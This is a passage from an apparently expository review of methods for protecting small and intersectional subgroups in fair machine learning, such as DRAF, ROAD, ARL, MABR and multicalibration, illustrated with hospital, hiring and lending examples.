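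Kearns and colleagues stop the division of people into ever smaller subgroups by limiting how complex a subgroup's definition can be and by giving little weight to small groups. This makes the measurement reliable, but a group's sample size has no bearing on whether it deserves protection. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out groups with too little data is a failing, but argue that auditors should still check every subgroup they can.

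An auditor can also choose subgroups for non-statistical reasons, such as a history of discrimination or a known way a decision could harm them. Both reasons apply to pregnant women in hiring, and the second applies when a hospital prescribes a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. These reasons don't produce a complete list of subgroups, but they justify checking a group of 25 people that an auditor who weights groups by size would ignore.

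## Does it help to debias for named combinations of attributes?

If a hospital records both sex and pregnancy, a developer can train a model to be fair to pregnant women as well as to women in general. The developer can do the same for any combination of labeled attributes by training a separate adversary for each attribute, training one adversary to predict the combined label, or penalizing the model for unfairness to the group defined by each combination.

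Using a separate adversary for each attribute is the simplest choice, but it misses cancellation. An adversary that predicts the combined label can detect it. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) prove in *INFOFAIR* that if a model's predictions are independent of the combined label, they are also independent of each attribute and of every smaller set of attributes.

The third approach can also cover partial combinations, such as white women of any age or nationality. Each attribute can then take either value or be ignored, so four yes-or-no attributes give 3⁴ = 81 possibilities. One of these ignores every attribute and so includes everybody. Excluding it leaves 80 groups: 8 defined by one attribute, 24 by two, 32 by three and 16 by all four.

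Partial combinations would be redundant if training achieved exact parity for the full ones, but in practice it leaves small gaps that can add up. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four subgroups of ten people. A model accepts nine people in each of two subgroups and one in each of the other two. The measure of Kearns and colleagues multiplies a group's share of the population by its gap from the overall acceptance rate, so every subgroup scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. But if the two favored subgroups are both men, the model accepts 90% of men and 10% of women, and women overall score 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

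Naming a combination can also make erasure more harmful. Suppose the hospital's adversary must predict sex and pregnancy together. If the model defeats it completely, the highest chance of pregnancy that the representation can indicate falls from 50% to the average of 2.5%. That would suit a hiring model, which should ignore pregnancy, but it would make the drug warning useless. Giving the adversary the true outcome would again avoid the problem.

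### An early test on tweets and biographies

*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods, neither of which uses the usual kind of adversary. The first, iterative nullspace projection, trains a simple classifier to predict an attribute from the representation, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. The second, constrained training, limits how far each group's true positive rate may differ from the overall rate. During training, it increases the weight on a group's constraint when the model violates it.

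They tested both methods on two tasks. The first was detecting hate speech in tweets, with 80 groups defined by the author's gender, age, race and location. The second was telling nurses from surgeons by their biographies, with eight groups defined by gender and whether the person came from a wealthy country. In the second dataset, 87% of the nurses were women and 90% of the surgeons were men.

Each method had three versions, which used the single attributes, the full combinations, or all groups including partial combinations. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between any group's true positive rate and the overall rate. The debiased models could lose up to about 5% of their predictive performance.

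| Groups used in training | Hate speech: projection | Hate speech: constraints | Occupation: projection | Occupation: constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 33.8 | 33.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Single attributes | 33.3 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 13.4 |
| Full combinations | 31.2 | 25.4 | 31.3 | 22.5 |
| All groups | 45.3 | 13.5 | 24.2 | 17.0 |

Adding combinations helped most with constrained training on hate speech, where using all 80 groups cut the worst gap from 23.0 points to 13.5. With projection on the same tweets, using all 80 raised the gap from 33.3 points to 45.3, which was worse than no debiasing. On the biographies, constrained training worked best with single attributes alone.

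Subramanian and colleagues repeated the comparison with an allowance of up to 10% lost performance. Across both allowances, training on all groups gave a smaller worst gap than training on single attributes in five of eight comparisons, while training on full combinations alone did so in only two. These comparisons overlap because some models appear under both allowances.

Part of the difference between the methods arises because constrained training acts directly on each group's error rate, while projection removes information without taking errors into account. Projection also works poorly with many groups. Deleting 80 directions in each round ruined the hate speech model after four rounds, so the researchers deleted only the one direction that best summarized all the classifiers. That direction may not be the one that matters for the group with the worst results.

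Chance may also have contributed to the 45.3-point gap. The test set had about 5,000 tweets, and only the hateful ones count towards a true positive rate, so the smallest groups may have had very few hateful tweets. The researchers also selected models by their average gap, which fell from 10.2 points to 8.6 in this case, so a developer who looked only at the average would have thought the method had worked.

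*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) calls this the earliest work on reducing intersectional bias in language processing, and says it shows that methods based on separate attributes are prone to gerrymandering. The hate speech results with constrained training support that conclusion, but the occupation results don't.

Later benchmarks were also discouraging. *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP* (Lalor, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested debiased language models on ten tasks, with up to five attributes per person. Debiasing reduced unfairness only slightly, and unfairness was often 20% to 50% higher for combinations than for gender alone. But the methods used on the newer language models targeted mainly gender, so the study shows that debiasing for one attribute does little for combinations. It does not show that debiasing for named combinations fails. The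 study also compared opposite extremes, such as older women with younger men, which tends to produce wider gaps than comparing women with men.

When Maheshwari and colleagues measured fairness across full combinations of attributes, they found that several popular debiasing methods did not consistently improve on ordinary training. Their conclusion depends partly on the score whose published formula penalizes equality. Chen and colleagues used measures without that problem and still found that adversarial debiasing for two attributes usually failed to narrow the largest subgroup gap.

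### Can removing each attribute protect the combinations?

After adversarial debiasing for age and gender, representations of tweets still leaked much more about the combination than about either attribute alone. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi nearly eliminated this leak without naming the combination, so the leak doesn't necessarily mean that the developer should have named it.

The FaRM method measures how many bits it takes to record a set of representations to a given precision. More varied representations need more bits. FaRM makes the representations within each group more varied while keeping the whole set compact, which forces the groups to overlap.

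One version of FaRM applies this separately to age and gender. The other handles both attributes in one calculation and removed the small leakage the first left. It still has no category for "older woman", because it counts each person as half a member of an age group and half a member of a gender group. So in this dataset, the adversarial method's problem seems to have been incomplete removal of age and gender information rather than the lack of a combined label.

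Debiasing for each attribute separately still can't prevent complete cancellation, which leaves no information about either attribute to remove. FaRM also lowered the score on the main task, detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, from 88.6 to 87.0 with its first version and 86.4 with its second.

Removing more information also did not always make the predictions more equal. After adversarial debiasing, the model's rate of predicting a mention differed by about two percentage points between men and women. The gap was about three points with the first version of FaRM and one point with the second.

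### One adversary for hundreds of groups

Adding attributes quickly produces more combinations than a developer can cover. Kim and colleagues worked with a dataset of 1,994 American communities and 18 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a community has a high share of recent immigrants. These attributes allow 262,144 full combinations. Only 1,180 occur in the data, and all but five of those each contain at most 1% of the communities.

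Their method, Doubly Regressing Adversarial learning for Fairness (DRAF), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It works as follows.

1. The developer lists the groups to cover. Kim and colleagues recommend every single attribute, every pair of attributes, and every full combination above a minimum size, such as 1% of the data.
2. Each person gets a code for every group on the list, +1 for members and −1 for everyone else.
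3. The adversary turns the model's prediction for each person into a score. It also gives each group a weight, and uses the weights to add up each person's codes into a single number.
4. The adversary adjusts both the scores and the weights so that the two numbers match as closely as possible.
5. The model adjusts itself to predict the outcome better and to weaken the match. Then the process repeats from step 3.

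The name refers to step 4, in which both sides of the comparison can change. An ordinary adversary tries to predict a fixed label, while this one also searches for the label that the model's predictions reveal most. The published formula for the match simplifies to

2 × covariance(weighted codes, adversary's scores) / variance(weighted codes)

If all the weight is on one group, this equals the difference between its members' average score and everyone else's.

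The classifier that accepts only Black men and white women shows how the search works. Suppose the adversary gives accepted people a score of 1 and rejected people a score of 0. With all the weight on race, the match is zero, because the average score is 0.5 for both races. With all the weight on Black men it is 0.67, because every Black man scores 1 while the average for everyone else is one third. If the adversary divides the weight equally between Black men and white women, the match rises to 1.41, since the weighted codes then separate accepted from rejected people perfectly. (The squares of the weights must add up to one, so each is about 0.71.)

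Kim and colleagues prove that the best possible match is at least as large as the biggest gap for any single group on the list, so keeping the match small limits every gap. But the bound can be very loose. If the list includes both men and women, the adversary can give them almost equal weights, so their codes nearly cancel out. The variance is then tiny, and the match is large even when the real gap is small. This doesn't seem to have caused trouble in practice. On a set of online comments, the weights settled almost entirely on one group during training, which makes the match close to that group's actual gap.

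With one adversary for all the groups, the number of groups hardly affects the running time. Raising the number of full combinations from 16 to 16,384 made training only 27% slower.

### What happens to the small groups?

DRAF deals with tiny combinations by leaving them out. On the communities data, a 1% threshold leaves at most 36 single groups, 612 pairs and 5 full combinations. Kim and colleagues justify this with a theorem about how far the gaps in the training data can be from the true ones. Ignoring smaller terms, the possible error is proportional to

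√(log(number of groups) / size of the smallest group)

Going from 100 groups to 10,000 raises this by only 41%, but shrinking the smallest group from 400 people to 25 quadruples it. A developer can therefore add many groups without raising it much, as long as none is very small. Pregnant women make up 2.5% of the patients in the hospital example, so a 1% threshold would include them, but it would leave out pregnant Black women if they made up less than 1%.

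Kim and colleagues compared DRAF with a penalty on single attributes and with their own version of Kearns and colleagues' method, which targets the worst size-weighted gap. All three methods did about equally well on two sets of census records with few small subgroups. On the online comments, the single-attribute penalty did worse for subgroups. DRAF's advantage was clearest on the communities data, where it balanced accuracy and fairness better than the single-attribute penalty, both for subgroups and for single attributes. It also did better there than Kearns and colleagues' method on single attributes, but Kim and colleagues don't claim the same for subgroups.

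We can learn little about small subgroups from these results, because the measure of subgroup fairness weights each gap by the group's size. Almost every combination in the communities data can therefore score at most 0.01.

In a separate test, the researchers sorted subgroups by size and compared each one's gap with and without DRAF. Large subgroups consistently benefited, and medium ones did if the threshold was low enough. At every threshold, the change for small subgroups was around zero or negative, with wide variation. Including small subgroups in training therefore did not reliably help them on new data.

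DRAF can also aim for equalized odds. On census records, this version reduced the largest size-weighted gap in true positive rates from 0.057 to 0.006, compared with 0.015 for FairICP, an adversarial method designed for equalized odds. Both methods lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 80.4%. About 76% of people in these data have low incomes, so predicting low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate. The debiased models were not much more accurate than that, and some of the improvement in fairness may come from identifying fewer high earners in every subgroup.

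### Mutual information methods

Kang and colleagues instead try to minimize mutual information, which measures how much a model's output reveals about the combined label. An ordinary adversary may miss some of this information and so underestimate the total. Their method, InfoFair, therefore adds a second estimator to distinguish people's real labels from the adversary's predictions. If it succeeds, the adversary has missed some of the information. Without this estimator, InfoFair reduces to adversarial debiasing.

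DRAF's adversary looks for the group with the largest gap, while InfoFair combines all the dependence into one number. InfoFair's second estimator is also weaker than the idea behind it, because it adds a score for the model's output to a separate score for the person's label. The sum can't represent a link between a particular output and a particular label, which is what the adversary is most likely to miss.

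Debiasing for two attributes together had modest results. The average gap between subgroups fell by 26% on Dutch census records, but by only 1.4% on records of criminal defendants and 1.5% on US census records. The method of Kearns and colleagues reduced the gap slightly more on the Dutch data, by 28%, but increased it by 158% on the US data.

Adversarial debiasing reached a gap of zero on all three datasets by giving everyone the same prediction. This happened partly because Kang and colleagues kept the version of each method with the smallest gap on validation data, and no gap can be smaller than zero. The result shows that adversarial debiasing can collapse in this way, but it doesn't show that it always does.

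*Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh et al., 2022) proposes a simpler method that penalizes every subset of the protected attributes. The method creates artificial records that keep only a person's gender, only their race, or both, and marks everything else as missing. It then gives these records random outcomes, so the model learns that the attributes alone predict nothing.

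Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested the method by predicting which law students passed the bar exam. The ordinary model correctly predicted a pass for 96% of the white men who passed but only 77% of the Black women who did. With the new method, the figures were 94% and 90%, and overall accuracy fell only from 87% to 86%. Deleting the race and gender columns helped less, raising the figure for Black women to 83%. An adversarial method was slightly less accurate than the new one at similar levels of fairness. The researchers suggest that adversaries become less effective when there are several attributes with many values each, but they did not test this.

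### Which groups should a developer train on?

All these methods assume that a developer who wants to protect a group should use that group in training. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, found that this can make matters worse. They started from a real case in which a model diagnosed disease from chest X-rays better for one sex than the other. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women.

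Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with four datasets, covering digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading shortcut was whether the patient had a pacemaker. In the training data, this shortcut gave the right answer for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, it was right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

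They trained models with four methods and up to 15 ways of grouping the data. Two give some groups more weight, one by sampling them more often and the other by concentrating on the group with the highest error. The third trains a separate final layer for each group. The fourth, by Zhao, Coston and colleagues, makes the groups look alike among people with the same outcome.

The choice of groups greatly affected the prediction score, measured on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1. Some groupings raised the score by more than 0.10, but grouping by the protected attribute, such as sex, lowered it in 10 of 16 experiments. The largest drop was 0.14, with the method of Zhao, Coston and colleagues on the digits data.

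The table shows how the groupings affected fairness between the two protected groups, such as men and women. It averages the results of the two reweighting methods.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off protected group | Gap between protected groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Protected attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Protected attribute and outcome | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
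| Shortcut and outcome | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Protected attribute, shortcut and outcome | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Grouping by the protected attribute did no better than grouping people at random. Grouping by the shortcut and the outcome halved the gap between the protected groups without using the protected attribute.

Counts explain the pattern. Among 1,000 training X-rays, 500 from each sex, the shortcut works for 475 patients of the first sex and 400 of the second. That leaves only 125 exceptions from which the model could learn not to rely on it. Balancing the data by sex changes nothing, because the sexes are already equal in number. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis gives the exceptions as much weight as the other patients, so the shortcut stops working, but only 25 of the 125 exceptions belong to the first sex. Balancing by all three attributes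 also gives the exceptions from each sex equal weight.

Alloula and colleagues found that the closer a grouping could bring the training data to the test data, the better the model performed, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97. Dividing groups more finely did no significant harm, and the reweighting methods still beat ordinary training when the researchers assigned many people to the wrong groups.

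These findings undermine the assumption that a gap between two groups is enough reason to train on those groups. The case for naming combinations still stands, since the fullest combination gave the best results. Its lead over grouping by shortcut and outcome is small compared with the variation between runs, but there is no sign that adding the protected attribute did harm. The results depended on whether the combination included the cause of the problem. If nobody had recorded the pacemakers, a developer could have combined sex with race, age and income and still missed that cause.

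The experiments cover only one kind of bias, a misleading shortcut that disappears when the model is in use. The researchers created this bias themselves, so they knew exactly what it was. Naming the cause may not help when a model does badly on a group because the data contain too few of its members, or because a disease looks different in them. Developers also rarely know the cause in advance. Alloula and colleagues advise them to study a model's errors before choosing groups, and suggest that it may be better not to intervene if they have no idea of the cause.

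They do not suggest changing the groups used to evaluate a model. Suppose a hiring model rejects pregnant women because it has learned to score applicants lower for recent absences from work. Debiasing for absences might help these women more than debiasing for pregnancy, but the developer would still need to know which applicants were pregnant to check whether it did.

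## Can subgroups that nobody has named be protected?

A hospital that doesn't record pregnancy can't train an adversary to predict it or give pregnant patients extra weight in training. Its records may still contain traces of pregnancy, such as a visit to an obstetric clinic or a prescription for folic acid, and several methods search for such patterns without a subgroup label. These methods can't help if the records contain no traces. If the records of 25 pregnant women look just like those of the other 475 women, any rule that uses only the records must treat all 500 alike, and the best estimate of each woman's chance of being pregnant is 5%.

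### Gaps within age bands

An adversary trained on the whole population can leave a large gap between men and women in a small part of it. Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, including 50 of each who are over 70. Among applicants over 70, its approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women, or ten more approvals. If it also approves ten more younger women than younger men, a gap of about one point, the overall approval rates for men and women are equal.

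When Grari and colleagues tested ordinary adversarial debiasing within age bands, large gaps tended to remain in bands with few people and in those where one protected group greatly outnumbered the other.

The goal is local fairness, which means small gaps between protected groups within each region of the data, such as each age band. Age doesn't become a protected attribute, so a lender may approve more 50-year-olds than 25-year-olds, as long as it treats men and women of the same age alike. A developer who knew the important regions could add a penalty for each one, but people disagree about which regions those are. To judge whether pay is fair, for example, someone must decide which jobs are comparable.

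### How ROAD directs the penalty

Grari and colleagues propose a method called ROAD (Robust Optimization for Adversarial Debiasing), which needs labels for the protected attribute but not for the regions. It adds a third network to the predictor and the adversary. This network takes each person's features and protected attribute and assigns a weight to the adversary's loss for that person. The training objective is

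task loss − λ × [average of (weight × adversary loss) + τ × average of (weight × ln weight)]

The predictor minimizes this quantity, and the weighting network maximizes it by giving high weights to people whose group the adversary identifies easily, because the adversary's loss is low for them. The predictor then gains most by making those people's group harder to identify.

The weights must average 1 within each protected group. If they only had to average 1 across everyone, the larger group would get higher weights even when the predictions contained no information about group membership, because an adversary with no information has a lower loss on the group it considers more likely. Most of the burden of making the model fair would then fall on the larger group.

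The temperature, τ, controls how uneven the weights can become. The term it multiplies is zero when every weight is 1 and grows as the weights spread out. A high temperature therefore makes ROAD behave like ordinary adversarial debiasing. For a given adversary, the best weight for each person is proportional to

exp(−adversary loss / τ)

We can apply this formula to the hospital with 500 men and 500 women. Suppose the model's output distinguishes the 25 pregnant women from everyone else, and an ideal adversary receives only that output. Its loss is zero for the pregnant women, because it predicts their sex with certainty, and about 0.72 for every other woman.

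| Temperature (τ) | Weight of each pregnant woman | Weight of each other woman | Pregnant women's share of all women's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 13.1 | 0.36 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 19.7 | 0.01 | 99% |

Grari and colleagues explain in the published version of their paper that choosing the temperature implicitly sets the size of the smallest subgroup for which ROAD ensures fairness.

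A temperature of zero removes all limits on the weights, so the entire penalty can fall on a single person. In an experiment on the COMPAS data, the penalty concentrated on one training example after another until the predictor gave everyone the same probability, the average outcome. This left no gap in any region but made the predictor useless.

### ROAD's results

Grari and colleagues tested ROAD on the COMPAS records, on 1,823 law school applicants and on 1,000 German credit records. They formed subgroups from ten-year age bands and, where race was the protected attribute, split these further by gender. (The appendix describes the same split for the German data, but gender was the protected attribute there, so this is probably a mistake.) None of the methods received the subgroups during training. The researchers considered only models with an overall gap of at most five points, then compared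 them on accuracy and on the largest gap in any subgroup.

On all three datasets, ROAD mostly balanced the two better than five other methods did. A simpler version, which applies the weight formula directly to each person, was less reliable. A network that sets weights from people's features tends to give similar people similar weights, so its penalty covers regions rather than scattered individuals. Two ordinary adversarial methods also reduced the local gaps slightly, although neither was designed to do so.

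The researchers then varied the definition of a subgroup on the law school data. They used age bands of 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, first for everyone and then for each gender separately. ROAD had a smaller worst gap than ordinary adversarial debiasing under 11 of the 12 definitions. The exception was 20-year bands covering both genders, which were the largest subgroups. This is plausible because larger subgroups have more influence on an ordinary adversary. Both debiased models were 60% accurate, compared with 72% for the model without debiasing, so ordinary adversarial debiasing alone lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points.

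The weight formula also shows that ROAD can miss subgroup gaps. In the lending example, the overall approval rates are equal despite the 20-point gap among people over 70. An adversary that receives only the decisions has the same loss for everyone, so every weight returns to 1 and the gap remains. Grari and colleagues derive these equal weights for any model that already satisfies demographic parity, and treat them as desirable. ROAD's success in the experiments suggests that subgroup gaps rarely cancel out exactly during training.

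Local fairness doesn't directly cover pregnant women, because there are no pregnant men to compare them with. The weights can only strengthen the effect that a gender adversary already has on pregnant women. They could help stop a hiring model from rejecting pregnant applicants, but they also increase the pressure to remove a drug warning. The tests also provide little evidence about groups this small, since the researchers left out subgroups with fewer than 50 people in the COMPAS data and fewer than 20 in the other two datasets.

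### An adversary that looks for mistakes

In adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the adversary searches for the kinds of people the model gets wrong, rather than predicting anyone's gender. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for developers who have no data on protected attributes, such as lenders legally barred from collecting it.

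The adversary takes each person's features and true outcome and produces a score between 0 and 1. The person's weight in training is

1 + *n* × score / sum of all scores

where *n* is the number of people. The adversary adjusts the scores to increase the model's weighted error, while the model learns to reduce it.

Suppose the hospital's model fails to warn any of the 25 pregnant women, and ARL's adversary gives them scores near 1 and everyone else scores near 0. Each pregnant woman then has a weight of about 41, and their combined share of the total weight rises from 2.5% to 51%. The model can reduce its error by using the signs of pregnancy in the records. A strong gender adversary would penalize this, but ARL doesn't require the model to hide any information, so the 50% cap on the chance of pregnancy doesn't apply.

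ARL is meant to make predictions as good as possible for the worst-off group, even if gaps between groups remain. Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with ordinary training and with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which gives more weight to whichever examples have the largest errors, whether or not they have anything in common. They used race and sex only to evaluate the results. The table gives prediction scores on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1.

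| Data | Worst-off group: ordinary / DRO / ARL | Smallest group: ordinary / DRO / ARL |
|---|---|---|
| US census | 0.867 / 0.869 / 0.881 | 0.875 / 0.933 / 0.942 |
| Law school | 0.790 / 0.683 / 0.798 | 0.824 / 0.729 / 0.832 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 / 0.616 / 0.658 | 0.774 / 0.704 / 0.785 |

ARL clearly helped the smallest group in the census data, but its other gains were small, and on COMPAS the worst-off group did slightly worse than with ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues suggest two reasons. The COMPAS outcomes contain errors, and an adversary trained to find mistakes can't distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong label. The protected groups were also harder to identify from the other data. A simple model given each person's features and outcome predicted race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on the census data. These figures are hard to compare because the accuracy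 of always guessing the largest group differs between datasets.

A method that used everyone's group label and gave small groups more weight did no better than ARL on the census and law school data, but it did better for the worst-off group on COMPAS. ARL can do well without these labels because it increases a group's weight only where the model makes mistakes. The adversary's design determines how fine the groups can be. Lahoti and colleagues used a simple linear adversary because a more flexible one can focus on individual outliers.

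They acknowledge that they can't promise any improvement for a group that leaves no signal in the features or outcomes. In the drug example, the outcome identifies the pregnant women during training, so the adversary could still give them more weight. But if nothing in their records distinguished them from other women, the extra weight could only make the model raise its estimate for every woman.

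ARL also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If past employers rejected pregnant applicants, a model trained to reproduce their decisions is counted as wrong whenever it accepts a pregnant applicant, so ARL would train it to discriminate more consistently.

### Hiding biases that nobody has named

In *MABR*, Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) combine a search for suspicious examples with an adversary that removes information. Their method is for language models that classify text and needs no labels for gender, race or any other attribute.

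At each layer of the model, a small network called a bias detector predicts whether the model will classify a text correctly. Its input is the layer's representation of the text, without the correct label. Yin and colleagues reason that if the detector confidently predicts success, the model is probably using a shortcut, such as linking "nurse" with women. They mark these texts as biased, along with any that the model gets wrong. Adversaries at every layer then learn to distinguish marked texts from the rest, while gradient reversal trains the model to give the two groups similar representations.

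They tested the method on classifying the sentiment of tweets, with the author's race as the protected attribute, and on predicting occupations from biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. The gap in the table is the difference between groups' true positive rates, averaged across classes as a root mean square.

| Task and language model | Gap: ordinary | Gap: MABR | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: MABR |
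|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 0.243 | 0.137 | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 0.261 | 0.126 | 77.9% | 76.3% |
| Occupation, BERT | 0.135 | 0.101 | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| Occupation, RoBERTa | 0.132 | 0.109 | 86.3% | 85.2% |

On most of these comparisons, MABR had a smaller gap than two projection methods that used the group labels. The researchers also didn't use those labels to decide when to stop training. They kept the latest version whose accuracy was at least 98% of the best achieved. When they gave the marked texts more weight instead of hiding what distinguished them, the gaps were larger. With BERT, for example, they were 0.168 for sentiment and 0.131 for occupation.

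MABR relies on the assumption that simple patterns in complex language tasks are misleading. This is reasonable for a classifier that associates nurses with women, but not for a hospital model. If obstetric visits make it easy to predict who needs the drug warning, the detector could mark those patients' records as biased, and adversarial training would then remove information about the visits from the model. The model would lose the same information as it would with a gender adversary, and the developer might not know what was missing. Removing this information could help in hiring, where pregnancy should not matter. Yin and colleagues measured gaps only between two large groups in each task, so their results don't show how MABR affects smaller subgroups.

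### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Another approach checks whether predictions are right on average within many groups at once, and corrects them where they are not. Suppose the hospital's model gives every patient a 10% risk of a bad reaction to a drug.

| Patients | Number | Predicted reactions | Actual reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| All women | 500 | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
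| Pregnant women | 25 | 2.5 (10%) | 10 (40%) |
| Other women | 475 | 47.5 (10%) | 40 (8.4%) |

The predictions are right on average for men and for women, but far too low for pregnant women. Multiaccuracy rules this out. It requires that, for every group *h* in a chosen collection,

average of [*h* × (outcome − prediction)] = 0

where *h* is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and the average covers all patients. For pregnant women, the left-hand side is (10 − 2.5)/1,000 = 0.0075. To correct the error, the model must raise their predicted risk to 40% and lower that of other women to 8.4%.

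Predictions can be right on average for a group and still be wrong for its members. Suppose the corrected model gives 20 of the pregnant women a risk of 30% and the other five a risk of 80%. The average is 40%, which matches the true rate if eight of the 20 and two of the five have a reaction. But the true rate is also 40% within each set, so the model underestimates the risk for the 20 women and overestimates it for the five. Multicalibration also forbids this, because it requires predictions to be right on average within each group at every level of predicted risk.

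Subgroups can be protected without being listed one by one. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) define them by a class of rules, such as all combinations of two recorded features. Their algorithm repeatedly searches for a group and a range of scores where the predictions are wrong on average, then shifts those predictions, until it finds no more large errors. They prove that for any collection of large groups, a suitable predictor exists that is only slightly more complex than the rules describing the groups.

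How well this protects pregnant women depends on how accurately a rule can identify them. Suppose 20 of the 25 pregnant women and 20 other women have visited an obstetric clinic. About 24% of these 40 women will have a reaction, so the correction raises their predicted risk to 24%. The five pregnant women who have not visited a clinic get the same 9% as the other women without a visit, although their true risk is 40%. If no recorded feature is related to pregnancy, all 500 women keep a predicted risk of 10%, and the model passes the test.

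Multicalibration conflicts with hiding gender. Under the 50% cap, a model that predicts pregnancy gives 25 pregnant women and 25 men the same score of 50%. That score is correct for the 50 patients together, but it is 50 percentage points too low for the women and 50 too high for the men. A multicalibrated model has to give the two groups different scores. In hiring, however, multicalibration has the same weakness as ARL, because a model can satisfy it by accurately predicting how rarely employers hired pregnant women.

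### When is the correction needed?

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets of records, images and text. They named 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset and measured calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, in the group where it was largest.

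On ordinary records, the correction usually did little for models that were already well calibrated overall, such as simple neural networks and logistic regression. It typically reduced the worst group's error by at most 0.01, although the reduction was 0.03 to 0.07 on mortgage records. It helped poorly calibrated models more, but a standard method that adjusts predictions across the whole population, without using groups, often did nearly as well.

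Corrections were more useful for images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, from 0.07 to 0.02 in one with tissue images and from 0.09 to 0.05 in one with product reviews. Jin, Ding and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* that ordinary training is sometimes enough, but a correction can usually reduce the error further.

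A correction can also make a model less useful. It needs data that could otherwise be used for training, and this lowered accuracy by about two points on the mortgage records. In one set of medical records, the original algorithm cut the worst group's error for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, from 0.186 to 0.104. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 83.5%, barely above that of predicting negative for everyone. Stricter fairness standards also require much more data. Under the usual guarantee for the original algorithm, halving the permitted error requires 16 times as many examples.

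The largest known deployment is at Meta, where Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that their algorithm is used on hundreds of models that together make more than a million predictions per second. They found that engineers often struggled to say which groups needed protection, so MCGrad requires only a list of features. It trains decision trees to correct the model's predictions, with the current prediction as an extra input. Each branch of a tree describes a group, such as women over 50 with a predicted risk below 20%. Correcting predictions for one group can make them less accurate for another, so MCGrad repeats the process until the predictions stop improving on separate data.

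On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%, measured over a large set of automatically generated groups. Two earlier multicalibration methods reduced it by 12% and 1%. At Meta, 24 of 27 live models performed significantly better with MCGrad than with their existing calibration, and the company switched to the new versions. On another platform, MCGrad reduced overall prediction error for 89% of 120 models.

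These results are more encouraging than those of Hansen and colleagues. One likely reason is that MCGrad's trees can improve a simple model's predictions in general as well as its calibration. The results at Meta also concern overall performance, so they show that the method is practical at scale but not that any hidden subgroup was treated better.

Small groups remain a problem. If the hospital tolerated an error of 0.01 in the multiaccuracy formula, it would not correct the error of 0.0075 for pregnant women, because the formula weights errors by group size. Tax and colleagues instead compare a group's error with the variation expected by chance. For the pregnant women, the model predicts 2.5 reactions with a standard deviation of 1.5, so ten actual reactions are five standard deviations above the prediction.

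But their algorithm, MCGrad, is more cautious than their measure. By default, each final branch of a tree must contain at least 160 people, and more when predicted risks are low (about 220 at a risk of 10%). MCGrad therefore could not give 25 pregnant women their own branch, even if the records listed pregnancy. If 2.5% of patients were pregnant, the hospital would need training data on about 8,900 patients to give pregnant women a branch. The limit prevents the trees from fitting noise, so lowering it could make the predictions worse.

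### Finding hidden groups in medical images

The methods so far adjust training or predictions automatically, but a developer can also look for the groups on which a model fails and then decide what to do. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognized subsets of cases that affect how well a model works. A single diagnosis can cover several visibly different conditions, and a model may recognize the common ones while missing a rare one. The researchers found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

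They looked for such subsets in three ways: adding more detailed labels, examining the model's errors for patterns, and having an algorithm search for groups of similar cases. The algorithmic search needs no subgroup labels, and even simple algorithms helped.

A hospital's existing labels may not match the cause of a failure. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) explains that failures in medical imaging often follow technical details, such as marks left by a particular site's equipment. It adds that methods for protecting the worst-performing group usually assume that developers already know the groups. A hospital could therefore compare results for men and women, and for old and young patients, without finding the problem.

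Grouping similar cases can miss a detail that causes errors, because the algorithm usually compares the model's internal representations and the detail may be missing from them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to discard details that don't help with the task.

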